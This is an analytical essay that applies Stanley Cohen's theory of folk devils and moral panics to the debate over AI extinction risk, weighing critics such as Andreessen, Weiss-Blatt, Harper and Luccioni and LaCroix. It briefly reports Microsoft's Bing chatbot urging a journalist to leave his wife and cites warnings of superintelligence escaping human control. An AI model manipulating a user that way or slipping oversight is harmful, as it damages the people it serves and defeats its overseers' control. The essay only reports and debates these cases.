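# Folk devils and moral panic in the debate over AI extinction risk

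## What Cohen meant by a folk devil, and how a moral panic is recognised

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm in which people treat a person, group or thing as a threat to society, out of proportion to the harm the target does. A folk devil is the figure they blame, reduced to a stereotype that stands for the threat. Both ideas come from Stanley Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), which studied how British newspapers, politicians, police and courts reacted to disturbances among teenagers at seaside resorts in the mid-1960s. Sociologists have since applied the ideas to muggers, drug users, single mothers and violent videos, and people now use "moral panic" in everyday political argument. Since 2023, critics have applied the term to warnings that artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans.

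### From Clacton to Parliament

The Mods and the Rockers were young, mostly working-class people who differed mainly in their clothes and in whether they rode scooters (Mods) or motorbikes (Rockers). The first disturbance was at Clacton, a small resort on England's east coast, over a cold, wet Easter weekend in 1964. Rumours went round that cafés were refusing to serve young people. Groups scuffled, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked some beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Cohen accepts that the two days were unpleasant and sometimes frightening. Police arrested 97 people, but only 24 were charged. About a tenth of the charges involved violence, and one was for obtaining an ice cream worth sevenpence by fraud.

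On the Monday every national newspaper except *The Times* gave the events a leading report. The *Daily Telegraph* announced a "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". After further disturbances at the Whitsun holiday in May, the *Daily Express* described a beach scene at Margate and Brighton smeared with "blood and violence"; the recorded violence at Margate was little more than two stabbings and a man dropped on to a flower bed. Local authorities put the damage at £513 in Clacton, £400 in Brighton, £250 in Margate and £100 in Bournemouth. Cohen checked each press claim against court records, local papers and his own observation. He found that the supposed gangs from London were loose crowds, many of the offenders were local, and most of the young people had come by train or coach or had hitched. Some of the exaggeration came from small reporting habits, such as writing "boats" when one boat had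 been overturned. When a boy told the Margate magistrates that he would pay his £75 fine by cheque, this was taken as proof that the hooligans were rich, although the papers knew he had no bank account. A speaker was still repeating the story to Cohen at a magistrates' conference four years later.

Newspapers also predicted more trouble, and reported it as news when none came. After a quiet Whitsun at Hastings in 1965, the *Daily Mirror* ran the headline "Hastings – Without Them". The groups' names and belongings also took on new meanings, a process Cohen calls symbolisation. "Mod" came to mean a delinquent, and a fur-collared anorak or a scooter came to mean a Mod, until the anorak or scooter alone was enough to provoke hostility. Headlines linked unrelated deaths to the disturbances, including that of a young man who fell from a cliff near Brighton. The secretaries of the Vespa and Lambretta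 scooter clubs felt obliged to say that their members had nothing to do with the fighting.

Officials then acted on this picture. Police leave was cancelled on holiday weekends, and the Royal Air Force flew in reinforcements. At Whitsun 1964 Brighton spent £2,000 on police overtime, five times its £400 bill for damage that weekend, though the police could argue that their presence limited the damage. Officers there marched Mods and Rockers to the station and put them on a train, and any young person with long hair or jeans had to prove that he lived locally before officers let him leave the station. At Margate thirty of the 46 sentences were fines of £50, while take-home pay in a sample of the offenders averaged about £11 a week. The magistrate, George Simpson, who was also a family doctor, called the defendants "sawdust Caesars" infected with a "vicious virus", and the national press made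 a hero of him. At Easter 1965 the Brighton bench refused bail as a matter of principle, so two juveniles spent eleven days in prison before being fined £5 each.

Cohen took from the sociologist Howard Becker the idea of the moral entrepreneur, a person or group that campaigns for others to recognise something as a threat and control it. In the seaside towns, hotel associations and chambers of commerce filled this role because they feared losing visitors. Some of them soon saw that their own alarm might frighten visitors away, and began complaining that the press had exaggerated. Becker had also noticed that campaigners are in an awkward position, because they have to claim that their proposed methods work while also claiming that the problem is growing. After Whitsun 1964 Harold Gurden, a member of Parliament who had already called for stronger measures against hooliganism, said that events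 had borne out his warning and that matters would get worse without action. In a Commons debate, the member for a Brighton constituency compared the mood of the town to the aftermath of an earthquake.

### The folk devil and the amplifying loop

By this stage the Mods and Rockers had become folk devils, which Cohen defines as "visible reminders of what we should not be". Cohen argues that every society keeps a gallery of heroes, fools and villains that teaches its members which roles to copy and which to avoid. A folk devil is a type in that gallery. Once the type existed, people judged a Mod as a bad kind of person, not just as someone who had done one bad thing, such as breaking a window, and they interpreted whatever he did in that light. Commentators also took him as a sign of something larger, linking the seaside fights to drug-taking, schoolgirl pregnancies, long hair and marches against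 nuclear weapons, a habit that Cohen labels "It's Not Only This".

Not everyone can be made into a folk devil. In the introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen discusses Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager whom a group of white youths stabbed to death in London in 1993. An official inquiry later found institutional racism in the police force that had failed to bring the killers to justice. The report had moral force and enormous publicity, but no full panic followed. Cohen argues that this was because the police had become the only target, and they had the power to deny or play down the charge, with the support of much of the right-wing press. He writes that a suitable enemy is a soft target with little power and preferably no voice in public debate. The public must also identify with the victim, which Cohen thought it did not do with young black men in the inner city, and people must agree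 that the evil reaches beyond the single case.

Cohen borrowed the order of events from research on floods and tornadoes, which distinguishes a warning, an impact, an inventory in which people take stock, and an organised reaction. The reaction doesn't affect whether a flood happens, but it can change what teenagers do next, so he also used a model from the criminologist Leslie Wilkins, usually called deviancy amplification. In this model, the authorities punish a minor breach of the rules, and the punishment cuts the offenders off from conventional society. They come to see themselves as more deviant, seek out others in the same position and break more rules. This brings further punishment, which repeats the cycle, and makes the group seem to outsiders to confirm its label.

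Some of what Cohen saw fits this loop. The main rivalry at Clacton was between Londoners and youths from the surrounding counties. The split into Mods and Rockers hardened later, partly because of the publicity. Spectators also began coming to the coast to watch. But Cohen never held that amplification must occur. According to *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008), a survey of the field, it proved difficult to show that the young people had come to see themselves as the warring factions in the newspapers. Cohen himself came to regard the causal link between panics and folk devils as the weakest in his book. He had firmer evidence for how the press, officials and campaigners react than for what their reaction does to its targets.

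### Five criteria

Cohen's opening description of a moral panic was a loose narrative. The sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later drew five criteria from it, which Cohen lists in the 2002 introduction. Most researchers now use these criteria, and each can help check whether a public reaction is a moral panic.

- Concern: people worry about the supposed threat. Repeated opinion polls can measure the worry, as can counts of news stories, speeches and bills.
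- Hostility: the worry turns into moral outrage at the people who embody the problem. A researcher can examine the words that speakers use for them, and whether the proposed remedies would punish them.
- Consensus: there is wide, though not necessarily total, agreement that the threat is serious and that something must be done, and most influential groups share it. Surveys that compare the public with the press and officials will show how far the agreement extends.
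- Disproportionality: the alarm exceeds the real harm. The check is to compare the claims with independent counts of offences, injuries or costs, or to compare the reaction with the reaction to other harms of similar size.
- Volatility: the alarm arrives suddenly and fades. Coverage or polling plotted by date will show a spike if there was one.

Even the original case meets these criteria unevenly. Hostility and disproportion are easy to document, and by 1972 the Mods and Rockers had almost vanished from public attention. Consensus is harder to find. Cohen questioned people whose work involved the young, such as teachers, magistrates, employers and youth workers. Just under half of them saw the behaviour as a threat, and more than 80 per cent criticised the media's part in it. Of 65 people he questioned at Brighton, nearly half thought the teenagers were ordinary youngsters out for fun. Neither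 sample represented the country, as Cohen says, but respondents in both were calmer than the newspapers. A researcher who reads only the press can therefore mistake the alarm of editors and officials for that of the public.

### Mugging, and the problem of measuring proportion

The best-known extension of the theory concerns street robbery. In the early 1970s British newspapers began to write about "mugging" as a frightening new crime, perhaps imported from America, and muggers became what the Open University's *Discovering disorder* calls a new type of folk devil. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and colleagues disputed that muggers had suddenly appeared and asked why Britain reacted so strongly when it did. They traced the reaction to the economic and political troubles of British capitalism. On this view, a panic can draw anger away from structural problems, which are hard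 to blame on anyone in particular, towards an identifiable marginal group, in this case young black men. It also lets the state present harsher policing as protection. Cohen had described separate outbursts that each depended on who campaigned, whereas Hall and colleagues saw connected episodes in which political and media elites kept control of public debate.

The argument depends on the fear of mugging having been excessive, and the figures do not establish whether it was. Sociology Twynham's *Stuart Hall Policing the Crisis* (2014), a teaching summary, reports the official statistics for the nearest legal category, assault with intent to rob. Recorded offences rose by an average of 33.4 per cent a year between 1955 and 1965, and by 14 per cent a year from 1965 to 1972. Hall's side stressed the slowdown, but offences still rose to about two and a half times their 1965 level by 1972, and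 someone who lived through that could reasonably have been worried.

Waddington pressed this objection in *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1986, reprinted 1995), asking what a proportionate response to the increase in street robbery would have looked like. To call a reaction excessive, a critic needs a measure of the real threat and an idea of how much alarm it deserves. Critics often have neither, and then calling a reaction disproportionate means only that they would have worried less.

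Cohen partly accepts Waddington's objection. He sees a tension between demanding a universal measure and admitting that people construct that measure themselves, but he denies that the problem is general. If about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, to use his invented figures, basic social science can show that a newspaper exaggerates when it describes a country flooded with bogus refugees. He adds, correctly, that forecasts can be scrutinised too. But critics can use a count of past claims to refute a headline, whereas with a forecast they have to argue about the reasoning behind it. The objection is therefore strongest where the feared harm has not yet happened.

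### Folk devils with allies, and hazards without a culprit

Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued in 1995 that the media had changed too much for Cohen's model to apply unchanged. The Mods and Rockers faced a national press that was nearly unanimous, and they couldn't answer it. Later folk devils have their own media, pressure groups and sympathetic journalists, so an attempt to start a panic may start an argument instead. McRobbie and Thornton also thought panic was becoming routine, because politicians use it to win consent and businesses use it to sell things. Cohen accepts that the media are more fragmented and self-aware, but he doesn't accept that panics happen daily, since a "permanent" panic would be a contradiction in terms. His material on asylum seekers also suggests that allies can get a group a hearing without winning the argument. By 2002 asylum seekers had many organised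 defenders, some of whom worked only on correcting press images, but the hostile coverage continued.

Sheldon Ungar's 2001 objection concerns the kind of threat. In sociology, a "risk society" is one preoccupied with large hazards that its own science and industry produce, such as nuclear accidents and toxic waste. As Cavanagh (2008) summarises Ungar, alarm over such hazards tends to start at the grass roots, whereas in a moral panic powerful groups usually define the problem from above. Experts disagree about the hazards and nobody can resolve the dispute, so we cannot judge whether the alarm is disproportionate in the same way. Cavanagh also notes that the classic model depends on a relationship between the powerful and the people they demonise. When a reactor leaks, the public is more likely to accuse a company, a regulator or a government, which can defend themselves more easily.

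Cohen drew a thin distinction between moral panics and alarm over technical risks. He did not count the British scare over "mad cow disease" as a *moral* panic, because people treated it mainly as a technical matter of safety. In his view the boundary disappears once the public sees taking the risk as itself a moral offence. He also noticed that when experts disagree about a hazard, people often stop arguing about the hazard and start arguing about whether the experts have any right to speak, and whether their expertise is just another form of moral enterprise. In this way, people on both sides of a dispute over a reactor or a drug can come to be seen as villains.

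### Justified alarm and denial

Cohen wrote in 2002 that calling a reaction a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated the extent or importance of the thing they fear, either in itself or compared with other, more serious problems. It does not imply that the thing does not exist or that the reaction is mere fantasy. Much of the quarrel over the theory comes from reading "moral panic" as "false alarm", a reading Cohen rejected. Whether people have exaggerated a problem compared with others depends on how the problems are ranked, and so on the values of whoever ranks them.

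People usually drop the qualification in public debate. The sociologist David Garland observes that calling a reaction merely a moral panic has become a common way to undercut the other side in arguments about social problems and risks. Campaigners have learned to expect the charge, and Cohen remarks that panics now come with a standard disclaimer that this is not just a moral panic. He also acknowledged that left-leaning scholars had mostly applied the concept to conservative fears. In *Whose side were we on?* (2011), he argued that moral panics can be good or bad, that the ones scholars study are always bad, and that those who study the subject have to take sides.

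Cohen also saw a use for something like a moral panic, even though disproportion is part of the definition. It could counter the opposite error, denial, in which the reaction falls far short of the harm. He distinguished literal denial (nothing happened), interpretative denial (something happened, but it is not what you think) and implicatory denial (what happened was not really so bad, or was justified). His main examples were torture, political massacres and distant suffering, which newspapers gave less space than a footballer's ankle injury. He said that his own politics meant encouraging "something like moral panics" about such atrocities, and he wondered whether campaigners could recreate the conditions of 1964, exaggeration included, to break through public indifference. That would concede a good deal to the people he had criticised, because campaigners would be using the same methods,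 even if for a good cause.

Moral panic and denial can both occur over the same subject, as they did with child abuse. From about 1983, reports spread that secret Satanic cults were torturing and sacrificing children. Cohen ranks this among the purest cases of moral panic. Over roughly the same two decades, children in British residential homes told senior staff and local officials about real, serious abuse, and met disbelief and cover-up.

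## The case that fear of AI extinction is a moral panic

Critics began calling fear of AI extinction a moral panic in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They were replying to two open letters and a series of newspaper essays that had just brought the idea from specialists to the general public.

### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly, but it did not seek to halt AI research in general. The letter made part of its case through questions about propaganda, lost jobs and whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". By early May it had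 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

On 30 May a group of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

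Between the two letters, writers began to describe future AI in religious terms. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, warned in the *Financial Times* in April that "God-like AI could be a force beyond our control or understanding", a line that Longreads highlighted in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-like AI* (2023). Hogarth wanted more safety research and some government oversight. In the *New York Times*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology campaigners Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote of "godlike powers" and an "alien intelligence" that humans had summoned. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went furthest, writing in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban.

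### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

A week after the extinction statement, Andreessen (2023) published the best-known reply, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a moral panic, which he defined as a "social contagion" that persuades people the technology will destroy the world or society. As evidence he cited the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old alarms about new inventions. He granted that many technologies have had bad results and, like Cohen, that people can panic about something real. But he argued that panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until people can no longer deal with the serious part of it.

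To explain who gains from the alarm, Andreessen borrowed a distinction that economists draw from the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. "Baptists" were sincere reformers who believed that drink was ruining society, and "bootleggers" were criminals who profited from the ban. In AI, he wrote, the Baptists truly believe in the danger, while the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up the biggest banks, but those banks are now much larger. He argued that such rules can therefore go wrong even when the Baptists are right about the danger.

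The Baptists are what Cohen, following Becker, called moral entrepreneurs, and the seaside hoteliers of 1964 show that a campaigner can also have a business interest. But Andreessen stretched the category of bootleggers far enough to include anyone who receives a salary or grant to study AI risk. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, followed one of the links offered as proof and found a Stanford project whose researchers had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

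Andreessen made two arguments about the danger itself. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because evolution has shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive. He also objected that the believers offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. The second argument is stronger, because a government can do little with a warning that no observation could count against. The first conflates having goals with being alive, but a chess program pursues checkmate without being alive.

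Much of the rest of the case concerns motive. Andreessen compared the safety advocates to a millenarian cult, a group that expects a catastrophe to replace the existing world with a purified one. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he remarked that telling people they are in a cult does not answer whether AI will kill them.

Andreessen had a financial interest of his own. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, identifies him as co-founder and general partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Such firms make their money from the kind of start-up he said regulation would shut out. He was also trying to influence legislation. Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote because he believed a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.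 If readers should discount safety researchers' claims because of who pays them, they should discount Andreessen's for the same reason.

### Headlines, money and the "technopanic"

In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt tried to explain how the alarm had spread. She recalled that journalists covering ChatGPT in late 2022 wrote mainly about copyright and students who cheated. She dates the change to February 2023, when the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose published a disturbing conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer remarked that a company would normally just fix such a fault and apologise, but the story had become one of the most-read in the paper's history. Editors then competed for the most frightening headline, with the same appetite for alarm that Cohen had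 found in the newspapers of 1964, until *Time* put "The End of Humanity" on its cover in June.

Weiss-Blatt also wrote that Musk supplied nearly 90 per cent of the Future of Life Institute's funds, and that Open Philanthropy supplied more than 90 per cent of the Center for AI Safety's. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. She put the movement's total spending on existential risk from AI since 2014 at about half a billion dollars, not counting work on nearer-term problems such as fairness or privacy. She quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that the same sum could have saved 100,000 people from dying of malaria.

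Half a billion dollars over nine or ten years is a little over $50 million a year. That money helps explain why organisations had arguments and spokesmen ready when journalists sought them out in 2023. It isn't evidence of whether the arguments are good, since sound causes need donors too. Weiss-Blatt was more dismissive in *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, an April 2023 Techdirt article in which she wrote of "Panic-as-a-Business" and listed the marks of an "AI doomer". One mark is making up fake scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, a test that critics can apply only if they have already decided the scenarios are fake.

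She noted that many people who signed the pause letter did not believe in the extinction risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers, which makes the alarm look less uniform than a classic panic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, signed the letter and has since told the public not to worry about extinction.

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) make the charge in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a policy paper for the Abundance Institute, an American think tank. They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. They accept that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics of AI argue calmly, but they object to "threat inflation". They list its signs: quasi-religious talk of godlike powers or end times, repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands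 for sweeping or even military controls, and silence about the downsides of those controls. They fear that frightened legislators will pass rules that stop useful inventions, and that talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks.

Their definition omits disproportion. A response can be intense and still fit the threat, so readers must rely on the list of signs to judge whether it does. Most of the signs concern style, and they work well for finding overheated writing. Yudkowsky's article shows several of them. But someone who correctly warned of a very powerful technology might also mention a film and ask for sweeping controls. The remaining sign, ignoring a remedy's downsides, is a better test because a reader can check whether a campaigner has considered them.

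Critics have sometimes checked particular claims as Cohen checked the seaside headlines. In their 2023 presentation, Harris and Raskin told audiences that half of AI researchers saw a 10 per cent chance of extinction. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panic Mongers Have Pivoted to AI* recounts how the journalist Kara Swisher challenged Harris on the figure, which came from a single survey question that drew around 150 responses, although the survey had approached 4,271 experts. Harris answered that nobody should trust one survey. Swisher had shown that he was attributing the views of a small and perhaps unrepresentative group to the whole profession, though the respondents may still have been right about the risk.

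### Harper and the extinction fears of the 1920s

Harper (2024), a scholar who studies the history of such fears, makes a more careful version of the charge in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*. He describes "extinction panics" as short, intense periods of pessimism about humanity's future that follow rapid changes in science, technology and world politics and then die down. He compares the present with the 1920s, when people had also just lived through a pandemic and were startled by new machines. In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote in an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" that mankind now held "the tools by which it can unfailingly accomplish its own extermination". H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, both on the political left, shared this fear.

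Some people in that decade feared thinking machines in particular. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), artificial workers wipe out humanity. When the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, biology professor Makoto Nishimura took the prospect seriously enough to set out to build a benevolent robot as a counterweight.

Harper calls these episodes elite panics because prominent people, worried about their own position in a changing society, create and spread them. They are therefore closer to the classic moral panic than to the grass-roots alarms that Ungar described. Harper does not say that the fears are baseless. Some past panics grew out of bad science, he writes, but nuclear dread during the Cold War was a response to a real threat, and Churchill, Wells and Haldane all foresaw something like the atomic bomb. In *Are we in the middle of an extinction panic?*, an interview with Illing, he said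 that AI carries real risks but that Silicon Valley tends to picture them through science fiction.

Harper distinguishes an extinction panic by its fatalism, the conviction that humanity is "flawed and beyond redemption" and will destroy itself whatever anyone does. This test differs from asking whether a fear is disproportionate. Someone who expects extinction and is resigned to it meets Harper's test, but a campaigner who thinks extinction likely and is working for a treaty does not. Harper wants governments to take AI seriously and fund work on it, and he cites the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons less than a year after Churchill's essay. Andreessen used the history of panics to argue against new restrictions, whereas Harper uses it to argue for international agreements.

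### The charge returns in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a technical employee who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His post passed 100 million views within days, which *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares with 6.1 million for a very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and about one million for one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was preparing a bill to pause AI development.

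Coxon said little that more senior people had not said before, so Lichtenberg looked to the audience to explain the reaction. Opposition to data centres had hardened since the spring, which made people readier to listen to the warning. Lichtenberg also drew on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. The 100 million views fit the volatility that sociologists look for in a panic, but they are not evidence for or against Coxon's warning, because a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

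Commentators soon revived the 2023 charge. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called Coxon the "media darling of the moment" and rejected the forecast, though he defended Coxon against false stories circulating online. Hammer (2026), in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering*, argued that two unpopular parties needed a scapegoat before the midterm elections and had chosen AI as a "weaponized bogeyman". He found it strange that company leaders were stoking fear of their own product. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and claims that the industry itself imposed the story. Hammer accepted that some worries are valid, such as a chatbot telling a troubled girl how to harm herself, and that some specific rules are necessary.

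Hammer compared the alarm to the Salem witch trials and to the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates of the Covid pandemic. These comparisons support different conclusions. There were no witches in Salem, so if the alarm over AI is similar, there is nothing to regulate. The coronavirus was real and deadly, and Hammer objects to what governments did about it. If AI is a real danger too, the argument is over which measures do more good than harm.

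The second argument is close to the one in Lind (2026), *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, which the magazine UnHerd filed under "Moral panics". Lind draws the Covid comparison in the headline but argues mainly about law. He holds that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the threats from AI. He writes, "There is no 'one' AI," and argues that people who want one comprehensive set of rules mistake a tool with many separate uses for a single technology. By November Pinker had returned to the subject with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

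### The argument from past panics

Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, relies almost entirely on the historical case and leaves out the charges of cultism and self-interest. After the First World War, he writes, a British prime minister predicted that chemical weapons would wipe out European civilisation in the next war, but armies hardly used them in the Second World War. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it, but the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. According to Mueller, people then became alarmed about Japan, China and terrorism, and the "cosmic alarmists", as he calls them, "were left with AI".

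James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a longer list of past panics in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. It includes a magazine's announcement in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, predictions in the 1970s that the earth could not support four billion people, and peak oil. He calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and says every earlier one proved mistaken. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar argument using base rates, the frequencies of similar past events from which forecasters begin. It argues that estimates should start at zero because that is the base rate of human extinction, although it acknowledges that the past is only a limited guide.

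These writers differ in tone and politics, but most of them rely on some version of the following argument:

1. Earlier alarms about new technology, or about the end of humanity, were exaggerated.
2. The alarm about AI has the same form as those alarms.
3. Therefore the alarm about AI is probably exaggerated.

The first premise has good support, though a list of failed alarms leaves out the warnings that came true. The argument depends mainly on the second premise. For the conclusion to follow, the AI alarm has to resemble the earlier ones in whatever made them wrong, but the critics mostly document a resemblance in language, imagery and press coverage. The famine forecasts failed because farmers raised yields faster than the forecasters expected, and nobody could have learned that by studying the forecasters' tone. Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he says posed a real existential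 threat. That fear also had prophets, films and best-sellers, so by his own account an alarm can take this form and be justified.

A critic also needs a reason to think that AI *cannot* do what people fear, and Andreessen tries to supply one by claiming that software has no goals. If he is right, the fear resembles the one at Salem in substance as well as style, because the accused witches could not do what people feared either. But the argument then depends on how AI systems behave, and the history of panics becomes supporting evidence.

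Mueller also objects to how today's warnings are phrased. Morgenthau said that catastrophe was certain, so every peaceful year counted against him. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade can say, if everyone survives, that he was 90 per cent right. Mueller is correct that survival would barely test such a forecast, but for the same reason it would barely confirm his own view that the danger was never serious.

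### The machine as folk devil

None of these critics appears to use the term "folk devil", so calling the imagined machine one applies Cohen's concept to what they describe. Andreessen and Hammer write of a moral panic, Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors of a technopanic, Harper of an extinction panic and Mueller of cosmic alarmism. The closest they come is Hammer's "bogeyman" and a phrase that the technopanic paper takes from the journalist Matthew Gault, who accused alarmists of "inventing a monster" and demanding that world leaders fear it too.

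AI fits the description of a folk devil in some respects. Andreessen complains that no newspaper story about AI is complete without a picture of a red-eyed killer robot, an image that works much as the fur-collared anorak did in 1964. Lind objects to the same kind of simplification by arguing that there is no "one" AI, since a chatbot, a medical program and a weapon are all treated as a single menacing character. Weiss-Blatt quotes Musk comparing AI to a demon: "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon."

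In other respects the godlike machine fits the role of folk devil poorly. It does not yet exist, so no one can compare its conduct with the headlines, as Cohen could with the Mods. A folk devil is also supposed to be wicked, and many safety advocates deny that the machine would be. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote that superintelligence would probably destroy humanity because it had become competent and had goals that differ from ours, not because it had "turned evil or conscious". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues reproduce the passage as extreme rhetoric. Nor can anyone punish the machine as the Margate magistrates punished the Mods. Any ban or licence would fall on the companies that build AI, which have the money, lawyers and political access that Cohen's folk devils lacked.

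## The case that AI companies feed the panic, and who gets blamed

A second group of critics agrees that people exaggerate the danger of extinction but blames the AI labs for the exaggeration. Andreessen also accused chief executives of profiting from alarm, but he wanted governments to leave the industry alone. These critics mostly want stricter regulation, and they think that talk of a godlike machine hinders it.

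### Luccioni and LaCroix's inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) state this view most fully in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They apply Cohen's model explicitly, which few people in this debate do. They reserve the term "folk devils" for the marginal groups of earlier panics and call AI a "scapegoat".

Luccioni and LaCroix begin their argument with the word "AI", which can mean a computing method, a single model, a product, the data centres behind it or a machine that nobody has built. There is no agreed test for what counts as AI, and they doubt that the things people call AI have enough in common to be one kind of technology. Speakers move between these meanings without noticing. In a 2026 interview, for instance, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI". The programs that help most with climate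 modelling and wildlife monitoring tend to be small predictive ones, whereas the new data centres mainly serve large language models. By using one word for both, Huang can offer the benefits of the small programs as a reason to accept the energy use of the large ones.

Lind made a similar point about the word and concluded that existing laws need only some changes. Luccioni and LaCroix also want courts to apply existing laws on negligence, competition and consumer protection, but they would add new laws for particular uses. Their point about vagueness is stronger against slogans than against more careful warnings. The 2023 pause letter, for example, asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, a fairly definite class of product.

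Next they argue that alarm over AI departs from Cohen's model in two ways. In the classic cases, campaigners outside the condemned group raised the alarm. Here, they write, it comes mainly from the chief executives, chief scientists and large investors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The classic panics also stigmatised a marginal group of people, whereas this one targets an imagined, human-like version of commercial software. If the public blames the machine, the people who designed and sold the real products may escape blame.

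Luccioni and LaCroix think the companies gain from this in several ways. Saying that a product could destroy civilisation implies that it is immensely powerful, and therefore valuable. The executives who give these warnings also ask for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build it before China does. Strict licensing, depending on its design, could burden small developers more than the established labs. The warnings also draw attention away from present conflicts over electricity, water, working conditions, copied data and who owns the technology. Applying Hall and colleagues' argument about mugging to AI, Luccioni and LaCroix argue that debating whether a future system might escape human control makes decisions about energy and labour look like engineering problems that only industry insiders understand.

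Finally, Luccioni and LaCroix argue that protesters who treat "AI" as a single enemy help to confirm the companies' picture of one powerful, independent agent, even though they mean to oppose the companies. Placards at demonstrations against AI show everything from killer robots to surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. The objection doesn't apply to residents who oppose a particular data centre. They have a definite target, and Luccioni and LaCroix themselves treat such campaigns as a direct response to real burdens.

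Luccioni and LaCroix describe their work as theoretical and report no experiment, survey or content analysis. They illustrate the alarm in the media with six headlines, and the protests with news reports and photographs of graffiti. They do not count how often coverage of AI mentions extinction, or ask whether people who read such coverage come to think more highly of the products. A researcher could test the effect on readers by showing an extinction warning to one of two groups, then asking both what they would pay for the product and which harms they want governments to deal with. Luccioni and LaCroix give a plausible account of how alarm could help the labs, but they don't show how much it has helped them or that the labs planned it.

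### Motive, effect and the lobbying record

In April 2026, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that examines automated decision-making, published *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). It begins with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have found a different method, talking about future catastrophe so that present harms look small. Documents from the American government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and then praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the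 United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril can name a meeting and a decision in the case of the cigarette companies, but he has only the order of events for the AI labs. He thinks it more likely that AI executives noticed the story's power than that they agreed on a plan. Officials may instead have changed their minds because of what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do, since both came out between the 2021 document and von der Leyen's speech. Altman's warnings also predate the negotiations over the AI Act. Platformer's April 2026 column *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes him writing in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

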